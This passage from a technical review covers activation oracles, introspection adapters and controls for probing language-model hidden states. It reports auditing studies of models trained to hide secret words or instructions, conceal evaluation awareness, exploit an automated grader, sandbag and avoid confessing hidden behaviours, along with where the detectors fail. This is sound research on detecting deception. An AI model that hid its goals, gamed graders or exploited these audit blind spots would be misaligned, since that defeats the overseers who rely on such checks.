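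Pan and colleagues had overwritten the copy's state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting, the states at the placeholders grew during training, reaching 20 times their original length when they inserted the state after the first layer and 100,000 times when they inserted it after the second. Adding the rescaled state solved the problem.

### One million training examples

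The training data for an activation oracle come from three tasks.

| Task | Examples | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the tokens before or after the saved states | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a text | 336,000 | Seven labelled collections |
| Answer a question about an instruction | 64,000 | The LatentQA data |

The first task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they want. The second uses labeled data on sentiment, verb tense and other properties, including the true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark collected. An activation oracle is therefore a supervised readout for truth, and it saves researchers from labeling data only for concepts outside its training data.

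In two thirds of the yes-or-no examples, the copy receives a single hidden state from near the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues chose this because a copy given all the states could often reconstruct the text and answer the question from that.

The adapters have rank 64 and act on every linear layer. Training took about 10 hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether variety matters apart from quantity by comparing two training sets of 400,000 examples each. The adapter trained on the set that included token prediction did better on most measures than the one trained on only the other two tasks, although it saw fewer questions with written answers.

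### Models that keep a secret

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. In the secret-word task, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had been trained to hint at one word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers prompted each version to reveal its word, inserted the resulting hidden states into the oracle and asked it for the word. The oracle answered correctly 21 per cent of the time, although it had trained only on states from the original Gemma model. The best white-box baseline, a method that looks inside the model, was correct 4 per cent of the time.

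In another task, a version of Llama-3.3-70B received an instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and followed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best white-box baseline. This is weaker evidence than the secret-word result that the oracle reads more than the text, because the prompt contains the instruction in a code that anyone can reverse, whereas the secret word appears nowhere in its prompt.

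The third task was to tell whether a model had learned to treat its user as male or female, and the oracle was right 97 per cent of the time. On one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no hidden states. That method starts a sentence such as "The secret is" and has the model finish it.

An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data scored 4.4 per cent on the secret-word task when given the states from the whole prompt, but 21.6 per cent when given only the state at the token that opens the assistant's reply. Finding the best token requires checking the oracle's answers against the secret, so an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't do it.

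An oracle can also describe what fine-tuning changed in a model. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's states on the same prompt and inserted the difference into the oracle. They tested six models trained partly on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. A GPT-5 agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the topic but not that the advice was bad. A specialised method that required tuning for each task did about as well. The formula discards length, so small and large differences enter the oracle at the same size, and its descriptions cannot show how much the fine-tuning changed.

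### Where a correct answer can come from

A linear probe's only information about an example is the hidden state, but an answering model may reconstruct the input text from the hidden states and answer from that text, use facts from its own training, or guess. Researchers can test for these alternatives by changing the answering model's input.

Researchers can give the adapted model the text and the question but no hidden states. If it answers as accurately as it does with the states, the task requires only the text. They can also keep the question but insert hidden states from an unrelated text. Any remaining accuracy must come from the wording of the question or from guessing.

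The strictest test uses a target model whose knowledge differs from the answering model's. For example, researchers could fine-tune the target on documents that place Madrid in Peru, save its hidden states at the word "Madrid", and ask the answering model which country the city is in. The answer "Peru" would be evidence that the answering model had read the target's knowledge, since its own knowledge would lead it to answer "Spain". This kind of information is called privileged, meaning that a person can get it only by looking inside the target model.

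*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) begins with the text-only test. The researchers used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy across the six kinds of fact.

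| What the answering model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| States, after LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| States, without training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The text, without states or training | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to the hidden states gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct each text from its hidden states at layer 15. An unadapted Llama given the reconstructions instead of the original texts again averaged 0.64. The states therefore contain enough of the text for the answering model to reconstruct it and answer from the reconstruction. This doesn't prove that the model does so, but it means a good score on these facts is not evidence of privileged information.

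### Invented people

To test target and answering models with different knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of these people, inserted the target models' hidden states into an answering model that had not been trained on the biographies, and asked it about the attributes.

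When people's attributes fitted their names, such as a person with an Italian name coming from Italy, the LatentQA-trained model was right about 33 per cent of the time on average. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent. With made-up names and attributes, it was zero. On the shuffled data, the LatentQA-trained model's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names.

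Li and colleagues next trained the answering model itself on the biographies with made-up attributes. Its accuracy averaged 24 per cent when it was given hidden states from a target model that had also learned the biographies, and 27 per cent when the states came from an ordinary Llama that had never seen them. A model that relied only on the hidden states should have failed in the second case, because the ordinary Llama had never learned the attributes. The answering model had evidently recognized the names and given the attributes it learned in its own training.

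A linear probe trained on the target's states as a control reached only about 25 per cent accuracy, with up to ten possible values for each attribute. The failures may therefore have occurred because the states contain little readable information about the attributes, in which case even a perfect reader would score low.

Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests partly to meet this objection. They rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 invented people and gave the fine-tuned target only "My name is" followed by the person's name. Their oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The prompt, including the name, contains no clue to the shuffled attributes, so reconstructing its text cannot explain the improvement.

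Better guessing might explain part of this result, because a trained oracle may have learned to answer briefly with a common food or sport. A stricter baseline would give the same trained oracle hidden states from the original model, which has no information about these people. Guessing is less likely to explain the secret-word result, because the oracle has to produce one particular word without a list to choose from. Together, the two tests are good evidence that activation oracles sometimes obtain privileged information. But the target models themselves correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the invented people, so the oracles missed most of the information the models could provide.

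### Vague and invented answers

Outside these controlled games, oracles have been less useful. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to check and invented details when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of text near the inserted state, which is unsurprising because 60 per cent of the training examples reward the oracle for predicting nearby text.

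In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways, including using text the target model had written and inserting states from more layers. They describe the capability gains as marginal, although the oracles became more pleasant to use.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested oracles on a property that changes from prompt to prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then gave oracles hidden states from before the sign appeared and asked whether the model believed it was being evaluated. Neither the oracles nor ten linear probes consistently beat chance, so the difficulty lies partly in the task, or in applying oracles and probes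 built on the original model to a fine-tuned one.

### Blind spots from training

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle read a fine-tuned model worse after training on that model's own states. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, trained a separate oracle on the states of each version, and compared how often different oracles named the hidden word.

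| Oracle's training states came from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on any secret-keeping model lowered the oracle's accuracy by 23 percentage points, and training on a model with the same secret lowered it by another 36. Linear probes could still find the word in the oracle's own hidden states, but it was lost in the middle to late layers, on the way to the answer. A plausible reason is that all the training states contained traces of the word, but these were hardly ever relevant to the correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore them.

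The figures are for models fine-tuned to give hints, with no ordinary conversations in the training data. When the models had learned to refuse instead, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Some of the inserted states also came from replies containing hints, so an oracle that reconstructed a hint could have worked out the secret from it. This makes the 94 per cent less impressive, but it doesn't explain why oracles trained on the same secret did so much worse.

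For an audit, it is safer to train the oracle on the model as it was before the suspicious fine-tuning. Auditors who train it on the suspect model should at least test it on a concept known to be present throughout the training states. If the oracle can't report that concept, its failure to report others is only weak evidence that they are absent.

### Confidence in the answers

An oracle answers in a sentence, without the probability that a linear probe gives with every prediction. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer with little basis. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a well-calibrated confidence score, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. They compared five methods on four oracles with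 8 to 27 billion parameters, using 6,000 trials of the secret-word task for each combination of method and oracle.

Simply asking the oracle for a number between 0 and 100 did not work on any of the four. One oracle, reading a model that was hiding the word "blue", gave a confidence of 100 per cent with both a correct answer and an incorrect one. Repeating the question was more informative. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers with some randomness and used as the confidence

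c = (number of answers that match the most common one) / 20.

This gave 75 per cent for the correct answer about "blue" and 10 per cent for the incorrect one. It was the best-calibrated method for free answers, and five labelled secret words were enough to tune the amount of randomness. With more labels, rescaling the probability of a single answer worked about as well and took much less compute.

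The best results came from having the oracle assign a probability to each word on a list of candidates instead of answering in free text. This forced choice requires an auditor who can list the candidates. It raised accuracy on every oracle, more than doubling it in some cases, and separated right from wrong answers better than any other method. In free text, generic words such as "secret" take up probability that could go to the right word. Forced choice also lets researchers compare an oracle with a linear probe. For the city statements, they can score each statement by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" and compute an AUROC.

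The scores hold only for a particular set-up. The largest Qwen oracle was 6 per cent accurate with states from halfway through the target model and 41 per cent accurate with states from three quarters of the way through. All the trials used secret words, so a confidence score tuned on those trials may be wrong for questions about deception or goals.

### Making a model describe its own training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) also train an adapter to produce answers in words. They add the adapter to the model they want to examine and ask that model how it behaves, without inserting hidden states.

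They start with a base model M and fine-tune many versions of it, each with a known behaviour, such as acting like a car mechanic who plays down safety problems. If Δ_i is the change that gives version i its behaviour, and A is the introspection adapter, they train A to minimise the average of

−log p_(M + Δ_i + A)(description of behaviour i | question),

with questions such as whether the model does anything unusual with certain prompts. The same A has to work for every version, so it cannot memorise one description. A second training stage rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

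An activation oracle describes the target model's state on one input and leaves the model unchanged, whereas an introspection adapter changes the model it describes and reports a lasting tendency across many inputs. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) formally defines the subject of the question as the difference in weights between the fine-tuned model and the original.

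Shenoy and colleagues tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to confess them. An AI investigator could chat with each model, use one auditing tool, and make ten guesses about the behaviour. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right for 59 per cent of models, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. The white-box tools included activation oracles.

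The adapter also worked on a model trained to exploit the flaws of an automated grader. With the adapter, the model's answers acknowledged 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. The 16 included one habit the model had picked up without being trained on it directly. But the answers never mentioned pleasing the grader, the goal behind all of these habits.

Much of the necessary information seems easy to access. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 69 per cent of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers. The rate of correct descriptions for held-out models also rose with model size, from 38 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77 per cent at 14 billion.

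The method's main weakness is that when a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, its answers often describe one anyway. On two models that deliberately underperform in tests, 33 per cent of the answers described underperformance of some kind, but so did 16 per cent of the answers from comparable models without this behaviour. A single such answer is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor needs to compare the rate of such answers with the rate in similar models. The method also requires hundreds of fine-tuned models before an auditor can use it on an unknown one.

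*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a rank-32 adapter to give Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant has just done in a conversation. The observer continues the same conversation in the same model, so it has access to the assistant's hidden states without their being inserted. It averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on tests that included detecting lying, flattery and cheating at programming tasks. An activation oracle averaged 0.796, below the 0.828 of an outside model that read only the transcript.

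The researchers trained two larger models from other families on the same data to test whether the observer's advantage came from shared weights or from its training data. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the assistant's own computation matters. But they did much worse than the outside model that had no such training, so part of the gap may come from the choice of models or from a training setup that didn't suit them.

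## Checking how much the readout learned from its own training

A readout's score depends on both the hidden states it reads and the labels it trained on. A probe that has memorised its labelled examples can look like one that has found a concept, and readouts with more trainable parameters can memorise more. Researchers use several controls to estimate how much of a score training alone could have produced.

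### Why training accuracy means nothing

With d = 4,096 and a constant term, a linear probe has 4,097 trainable numbers. Suppose a researcher collects 4,097 hidden states and labels each one by tossing a coin. The probe fits the labels perfectly if

w·h_i + b = y_i for every i, where y_i is 1 for heads and −1 for tails.

These are 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. They have a solution whenever no single flat boundary passes through all the points. In two dimensions, for example, a line can separate three points under all eight labellings, as long as the points are not on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the remaining pair in the other.

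For n points in general position in d dimensions, the share of labellings that a flat boundary can separate equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 coin tosses. For d = 4,096, this share is 100 per cent up to 4,097 points, about 98 per cent for 8,000, half for 8,194 and about 1 per cent for 8,400. The 1,496 city statements are far fewer than 4,097, so a probe without a penalty could fit any labels for them. Even with the roughly 8,300 training passages about ambition that Abdelwahab and colleagues used, a flat boundary could separate about one random labelling in eight.

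Accuracy on held-out examples is the minimum requirement, but it rules out memorisation only if those examples share nothing with the training set that a probe could have memorised. In grammar studies, where each word of a sentence is an example, most words in the test set also occur in the training set.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much this overlap could help. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a singular noun, an adjective or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" got the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. These labels are unrelated to grammar, but a probe can learn them by memorising each word's tag.

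Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it with about 40,000 training sentences on ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
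| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 on the arbitrary ones. This shows that the network had the capacity to memorise most of the real tags, but doesn't prove that it did. Dropout, which is commonly used to limit overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not help, and the network's selectivity with it was 4.1. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity by using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a well-chosen penalty on the weights.

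A second task was to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. In the control version, each vocabulary word had one fixed target, which was either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe that compares two hidden states through one matrix was 89.0 per cent accurate on the real task and 82.4 per cent on the control. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0 per cent, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang suggest that some information about sentence structure is nonlinear and that the simpler probe cannot extract it. If so, choosing the probe with the highest selectivity would miss that information.

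For a truth probe, the control task should assign random labels by fact rather than by word. Suppose a dataset states each pairing of a city and a country in five different wordings. A researcher could choose a random label for each pairing, such as "Madrid, Spain", and give it to all five statements. A probe can then succeed on the control task by memorising pairings if some wordings of a pairing are in the training set and others are in the test set. Keeping all five in the same set should bring the control score down to chance.

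### Shuffled labels are a different control

Many researchers instead shuffle the labels example by example. Barez and colleagues, for instance, describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and they omit the rule that a given word always gets the same label. If each label is drawn independently at random, nothing in the training set helps predict the test labels, so even the most flexible probe scores at chance and selectivity equals accuracy minus a constant.

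Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels of their training examples, and accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50 per cent at every layer of every model. They took this as a sign that their probes had not themselves learned the concepts. But a probe with a billion parameters would also have scored about 50 per cent, so the test doesn't measure how much the probes could learn. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that some of the accuracy may still come from the probe.

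Shuffling the labels helps find leaks, which are errors that let information about the test labels into the training or the choice of readout. For example, if a researcher picks the best of 32 layers by its score on 200 test statements, shuffled labels would give about 57 per cent instead of 50, assuming independent errors. A score that far above chance on meaningless labels shows that the test set influenced the choice of layer.

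Shuffling labels can also expose a bad train/test split, but only if examples built from the same source item keep a common label. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes earlier work on the same model in which examples from the same source item ended up in both the training set and the test set, which inflated the results. With such a split, a probe can still score above chance after the labels of whole source items are shuffled, because it can recognise the source, and this reveals the leak.

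Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both learnable random labels and a restricted shuffle. They took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted which states would lead to a correct answer. States from earlier in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so the probe might have been detecting only a state's position.

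Their first control gave all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe could learn only by recognising positions. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 with the real labels, about 0.62 with the random labels and about 0.55 with the shuffled labels. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. The numbers for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar, except on one task where the probe trained on real labels was close to chance and scored slightly below the first control.

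### Untrained models

Control tasks are meant to isolate the probe's contribution, but control scores also depend on the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn these tasks, because nothing in a model's training would lead it to represent arbitrary tags. To learn the tags, though, the probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state, and some hidden states make this easier than others. The same linear probe got different control scores on different states.

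| Hidden states | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 |

Probes on the second layer are slightly less accurate than probes on the first, and hardly more accurate than probes on layers with random weights. The control scores suggest that this is because word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the model has computed about grammar. Hewitt and Liang favour this explanation.

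*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether control scores measure only the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

The untrained layers in the table are themselves a control. If a probe does as well on a network with random weights as on the trained model, its success is not evidence of anything the model learned. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used this baseline for part-of-speech tags and for a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. Their probe was a neural network with 1,000 hidden units. When it was trained on all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, a randomly initialised network was only 3 points behind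 the best trained language model on part-of-speech tags and 8 points behind on the finer set.

With 1 per cent of the labels, the untrained network scored below every trained model and below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that with enough labels the probes had memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state. Probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained model, which supports their explanation.

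For their untrained baselines, Zhang and Bowman randomised the entire network, while Hewitt and Liang put random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The second baseline is stricter because the vectors already contain much of what a model learns about individual words. A probe for truth should fail on held-out cities with either baseline, because random weights contain no geographical information. If it succeeds anyway, the statements must contain some other clue to whether they are true.

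### Description length

In these experiments, differences between probes appeared only when researchers used fewer labels or smaller probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard the labels are to learn. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the hidden states, the shorter her message.

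In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on everything sent so far, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state, earlier blocks),

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block.

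Suppose Alice sends 1,000 true-or-false labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. One probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 examples and 0.95 after 500, so the message takes 100 + 61 + 37 = 198 bits. Another probe gives it only 0.6 after 100 examples but also reaches 0.95 after 500. The two probes would score the same on a test at the end of training, but the second one's message takes 100 + 295 + 37 = 432 bits.

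The other version, variational coding, sends the probe along with the labels, so the code length is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, at whatever precision the task requires, plus the bits needed for the labels given those weights. A probe that has to memorise thousands of words takes many bits to describe.

Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5 per cent for the real tags and 91.9 for the arbitrary ones. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the arbitrary ones, and the variational code took 85 and 470. On the word vectors below the first layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags (96.3 per cent versus 93.7), but their online code was still longer (302 kilobits versus 173). The code lengths stayed stable across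 ten probe sizes and depths, while selectivity depends heavily on the probe's size and depth.

Online coding needs only an ordinary probe and a series of growing training sets, so it suits most studies. A short code does not show that the probe is reading the intended concept, because a confound that matches the labels and is easy to read from the hidden states will produce a code just as short.

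### Varying rank and training-set size

Researchers can study capacity more simply by plotting accuracy against it. A linear probe for part-of-speech tagging uses a weight matrix to produce 45 scores, and researchers can limit that matrix's rank. At rank 10, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe lost 0.2 points of accuracy on the real tags and 7.2 on the control tags. A true-or-false probe has one weight vector, so its rank is already one. To restrict it further, researchers first project the hidden states onto a few directions chosen without the labels.

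Abdelwahab and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which hidden states vary most. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe was 74 per cent accurate with 20 components, 78 with 40, 80 with 80, and 91 with all 4,096 dimensions. A probe with 20 weights cannot memorise thousands of passages, so its accuracy is much better evidence against memorisation than their test with shuffled labels.

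The 11 points gained beyond 80 components are harder to interpret. They could reflect overfitting to quirks that the training and test passages share, or a part of the concept that lies along low-variance directions, which principal component analysis discards. Plotting accuracy against the number of labeled examples helps to distinguish these explanations. A probe should need few examples to find a simple pattern, but should keep improving with more examples if it relies on many separate clues.

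### The case for the best probe

All these controls favour simple probes or easy learning. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this preference is mistaken if the aim is to measure how much information hidden states contain. Let T be the label and R the hidden state. The information R provides about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

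where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average log loss on new data is never below H(T | R), apart from sampling error. H(T) minus that loss is therefore a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the best bound, no matter how complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer.

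Pimentel and colleagues then show that the true amount is known in advance. A model computes its hidden states from the text S, and processing can't add information about the label, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If different texts always produce different hidden states, someone with unlimited computing power could recover a text from its full set of hidden states. Those states then contain exactly as much information about the text's grammar as the text itself. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn something about language from perfect probes, but nothing about the model.

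They also object to control tasks. In real language "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. Probes score higher on selectivity if they are bad at building such a table, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Another baseline replaces each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word and measures how much information is lost. In a test of multilingual BERT on eleven languages, the hidden states provided more measurable information about parts of speech than ordinary word vectors in only five. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. In theory the true gain cannot be negative, because the hidden state also identifies the word. The estimate was negative because the probe could not extract all the information from a limited training set.

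That result supports the usual reply to Pimentel and colleagues, which is that probes should measure how easily information can be extracted. Ease matters because a model's later layers have to use a hidden state as it is and perform only limited computation on it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable goal but call for a rigorous definition of ease, and they point out that counting a probe's layers is not one. Description length is one attempt at such a definition.

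A finite training set limits what a probe can learn from its labels. Whether "Madrid is in Spain" is true follows from the sentence and the facts of geography, so in Pimentel's sense the sentence contains all the information about the label. But a probe trained on a thousand other cities cannot learn where Madrid is from those labels, apart from clues such as the language of the name. If it classifies held-out cities correctly and such clues do not explain its success, the knowledge must come from the model. The choice of probe matters more for grammar, because nearly a million labelled words can teach a probe a good deal of it from scratch.

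The readout that performs best on a realistic held-out set is a sensible choice for a detector. Researchers who want to make claims about how a model represents a concept also need to train a simple probe and compare how much capacity and data each readout required.

### Othello and the coding of labels

A simple probe can also fail for a reason unrelated to how much the model has worked out. Researchers trained a model called OthelloGPT only to predict legal next moves from lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. The model was never given the board. The researchers then tried to read the state of each square from the model's hidden states, using the labels "empty", "black" and "white". Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes succeeded, and changing the hidden states according to the nonlinear probes changed the predicted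 moves.

Neel Nanda later relabelled the squares as "empty", "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes worked.

The two codings differ by a multiplication. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let m be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

q = cm

is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose the hidden state has one direction for q and another for m. Black discs are then at the points (q, m) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are opposite corners of a square, the labelling that no straight line can separate. A nonlinear probe can multiply q by m and recover the colour, but the multiplication takes place in the probe.

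A gap between linear and nonlinear probes can therefore mean that the researchers chose labels that don't match the model's own variables. If they suspect a hidden variable, they can fit a separate linear probe for each of its values. When Black is to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour would succeed on those positions. A second probe would succeed on positions with White to move, but its weights would point in the opposite direction, which would reveal that colour is the product of whose piece it is and whose turn it is.

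### The same controls for adapters

Adapters make these problems worse because a set of rank-16 adapters can have about 17 million trainable parameters, and training them also changes the hidden states. Four of the controls also apply to adapters.

The first check is to train the same adapters on arbitrary labels. For a detector of invented names and dates, a researcher could assign each name a random label, use that label for every mention of the name, and test on new passages that contain the same names. The linear probe needs the same control for comparison. If the adapters improve on the probe's score much more with arbitrary labels than with real ones, memorisation could explain their advantage on the real task.

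The second check is to train adapters of the same rank in a model with random weights. If the adapter probe still does well, the labels can be learned without anything the model acquired in its original training. If it fails, the original training matters, but the test cannot show whether the concept was already present before the adapters were added or the adapters computed it from other information in the model.

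The third control is to match the number of parameters. Researchers can compare the adapters with an equally large nonlinear probe on frozen states, or they can keep the adapters the same size and move them to other parts of the model. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports a test of placement in models that read images and text. The models had to learn a new labelling rule from 16 labelled images in the prompt. Adapters in the early and middle layers and in the part that connects images to text raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.91. An adapter of equal size in the late layers did not help and could push accuracy below chance. Although the task was learning from a prompt rather than reading a concept, the result shows that parameter count alone does not determine what an adapter can do.

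Finally, researchers can train the adapter probe and the frozen linear probe on increasing numbers of labels and compare their learning curves. The adapter probe's advantage should appear with few labels and then level off if adapters mainly make existing information easier to read, but should keep growing if they learn the task from the labels. Continued growth is ambiguous, though, because a readout with millions of parameters may need more data just to train properly.

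Obeso and colleagues and Ridder and colleagues both compare frozen models with adapted ones. Neither comparison includes arbitrary labels, an untrained base model, or a frozen-model readout with as many parameters as the adapters. Other studies may have run these controls.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Even a very small adapter can teach a model new facts, so an adapter's size doesn't show that it only revealed an existing ability. Researchers sometimes make that inference, and the success of rank-one adapters on reasoning tasks can make it seem plausible. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected questions that Llama-3.1-8B never answered correctly under several different prompts and trained rank-one adapters on the answers. The model learned all the facts when trained on 500 of them, and 98 per cent when trained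 on 3,000.

These adapters act on three matrices in each of 32 layers and have about 1.8 million trainable parameters in total, or roughly 590 per fact for 3,000 facts. A low-rank adapter can therefore still memorise a great deal. Pletenev and colleagues tested the model on the same facts it had trained on, to see whether it had stored them, so their result doesn't show that a small adapter can teach a skill that extends to new cases.

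Training also changed the model's answers about other facts, and in almost all the experiments, more of these answers got worse than improved. When the training data favoured certain answers, the model shifted towards them. An adapter probe could pick up a similar bias from its labels.

However, Pletenev and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others, who found that models have difficulty acquiring new facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to make better use of knowledge they already have. The two findings are compatible because an adapter can add new facts and also improve the model's use of existing knowledge. The balance depends on the training data and how long training lasts.

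For a truth readout, a researcher could separate the two effects by sorting held-out facts by whether the unmodified model ever answers a question about them correctly. If the adapters improve detection mainly on facts the model could already answer correctly, they have probably made information already in the model easier to read. If they help just as much on the other facts, the improvement must come from something else, such as patterns in which claims tend to be false.

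## Checking whether surface features of the text explain the result

A probe can pass every check on its capacity and still have learned a confound, such as the length of the text. Its selectivity would be high because length doesn't help predict arbitrary labels. Comparison with a probe trained on an untrained model may reveal a confound as simple as length, but it is less likely to reveal one such as the text's genre or an instruction in the prompt, which training can make much easier to read from the hidden states.

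Researchers test whether a probe depends on such clues by comparing it with predictors that use only the clues, or by changing the data so that the clues no longer help. The quickest of these tests takes minutes and needs no language model, while the most laborious requires a new dataset.

### Classifiers that see only the text

The cheapest test trains a classifier on the text itself, using the same labels and the same training and test sets as the probe. Its usual features are word counts weighted by TF-IDF:

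weight of a word in a text = (count in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word).

A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero, and rarer words get larger weights. Using sequences of three to five characters instead of words also picks up punctuation, spelling and word endings.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares a probe for ten emotions with several baselines.

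| Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the starting token vectors | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The test with shuffled labels shows no problem. However, the layer-11 probe scores 53.6 points above chance, and word counts alone score 44.6 points above chance. Only the remaining 9 points could be evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

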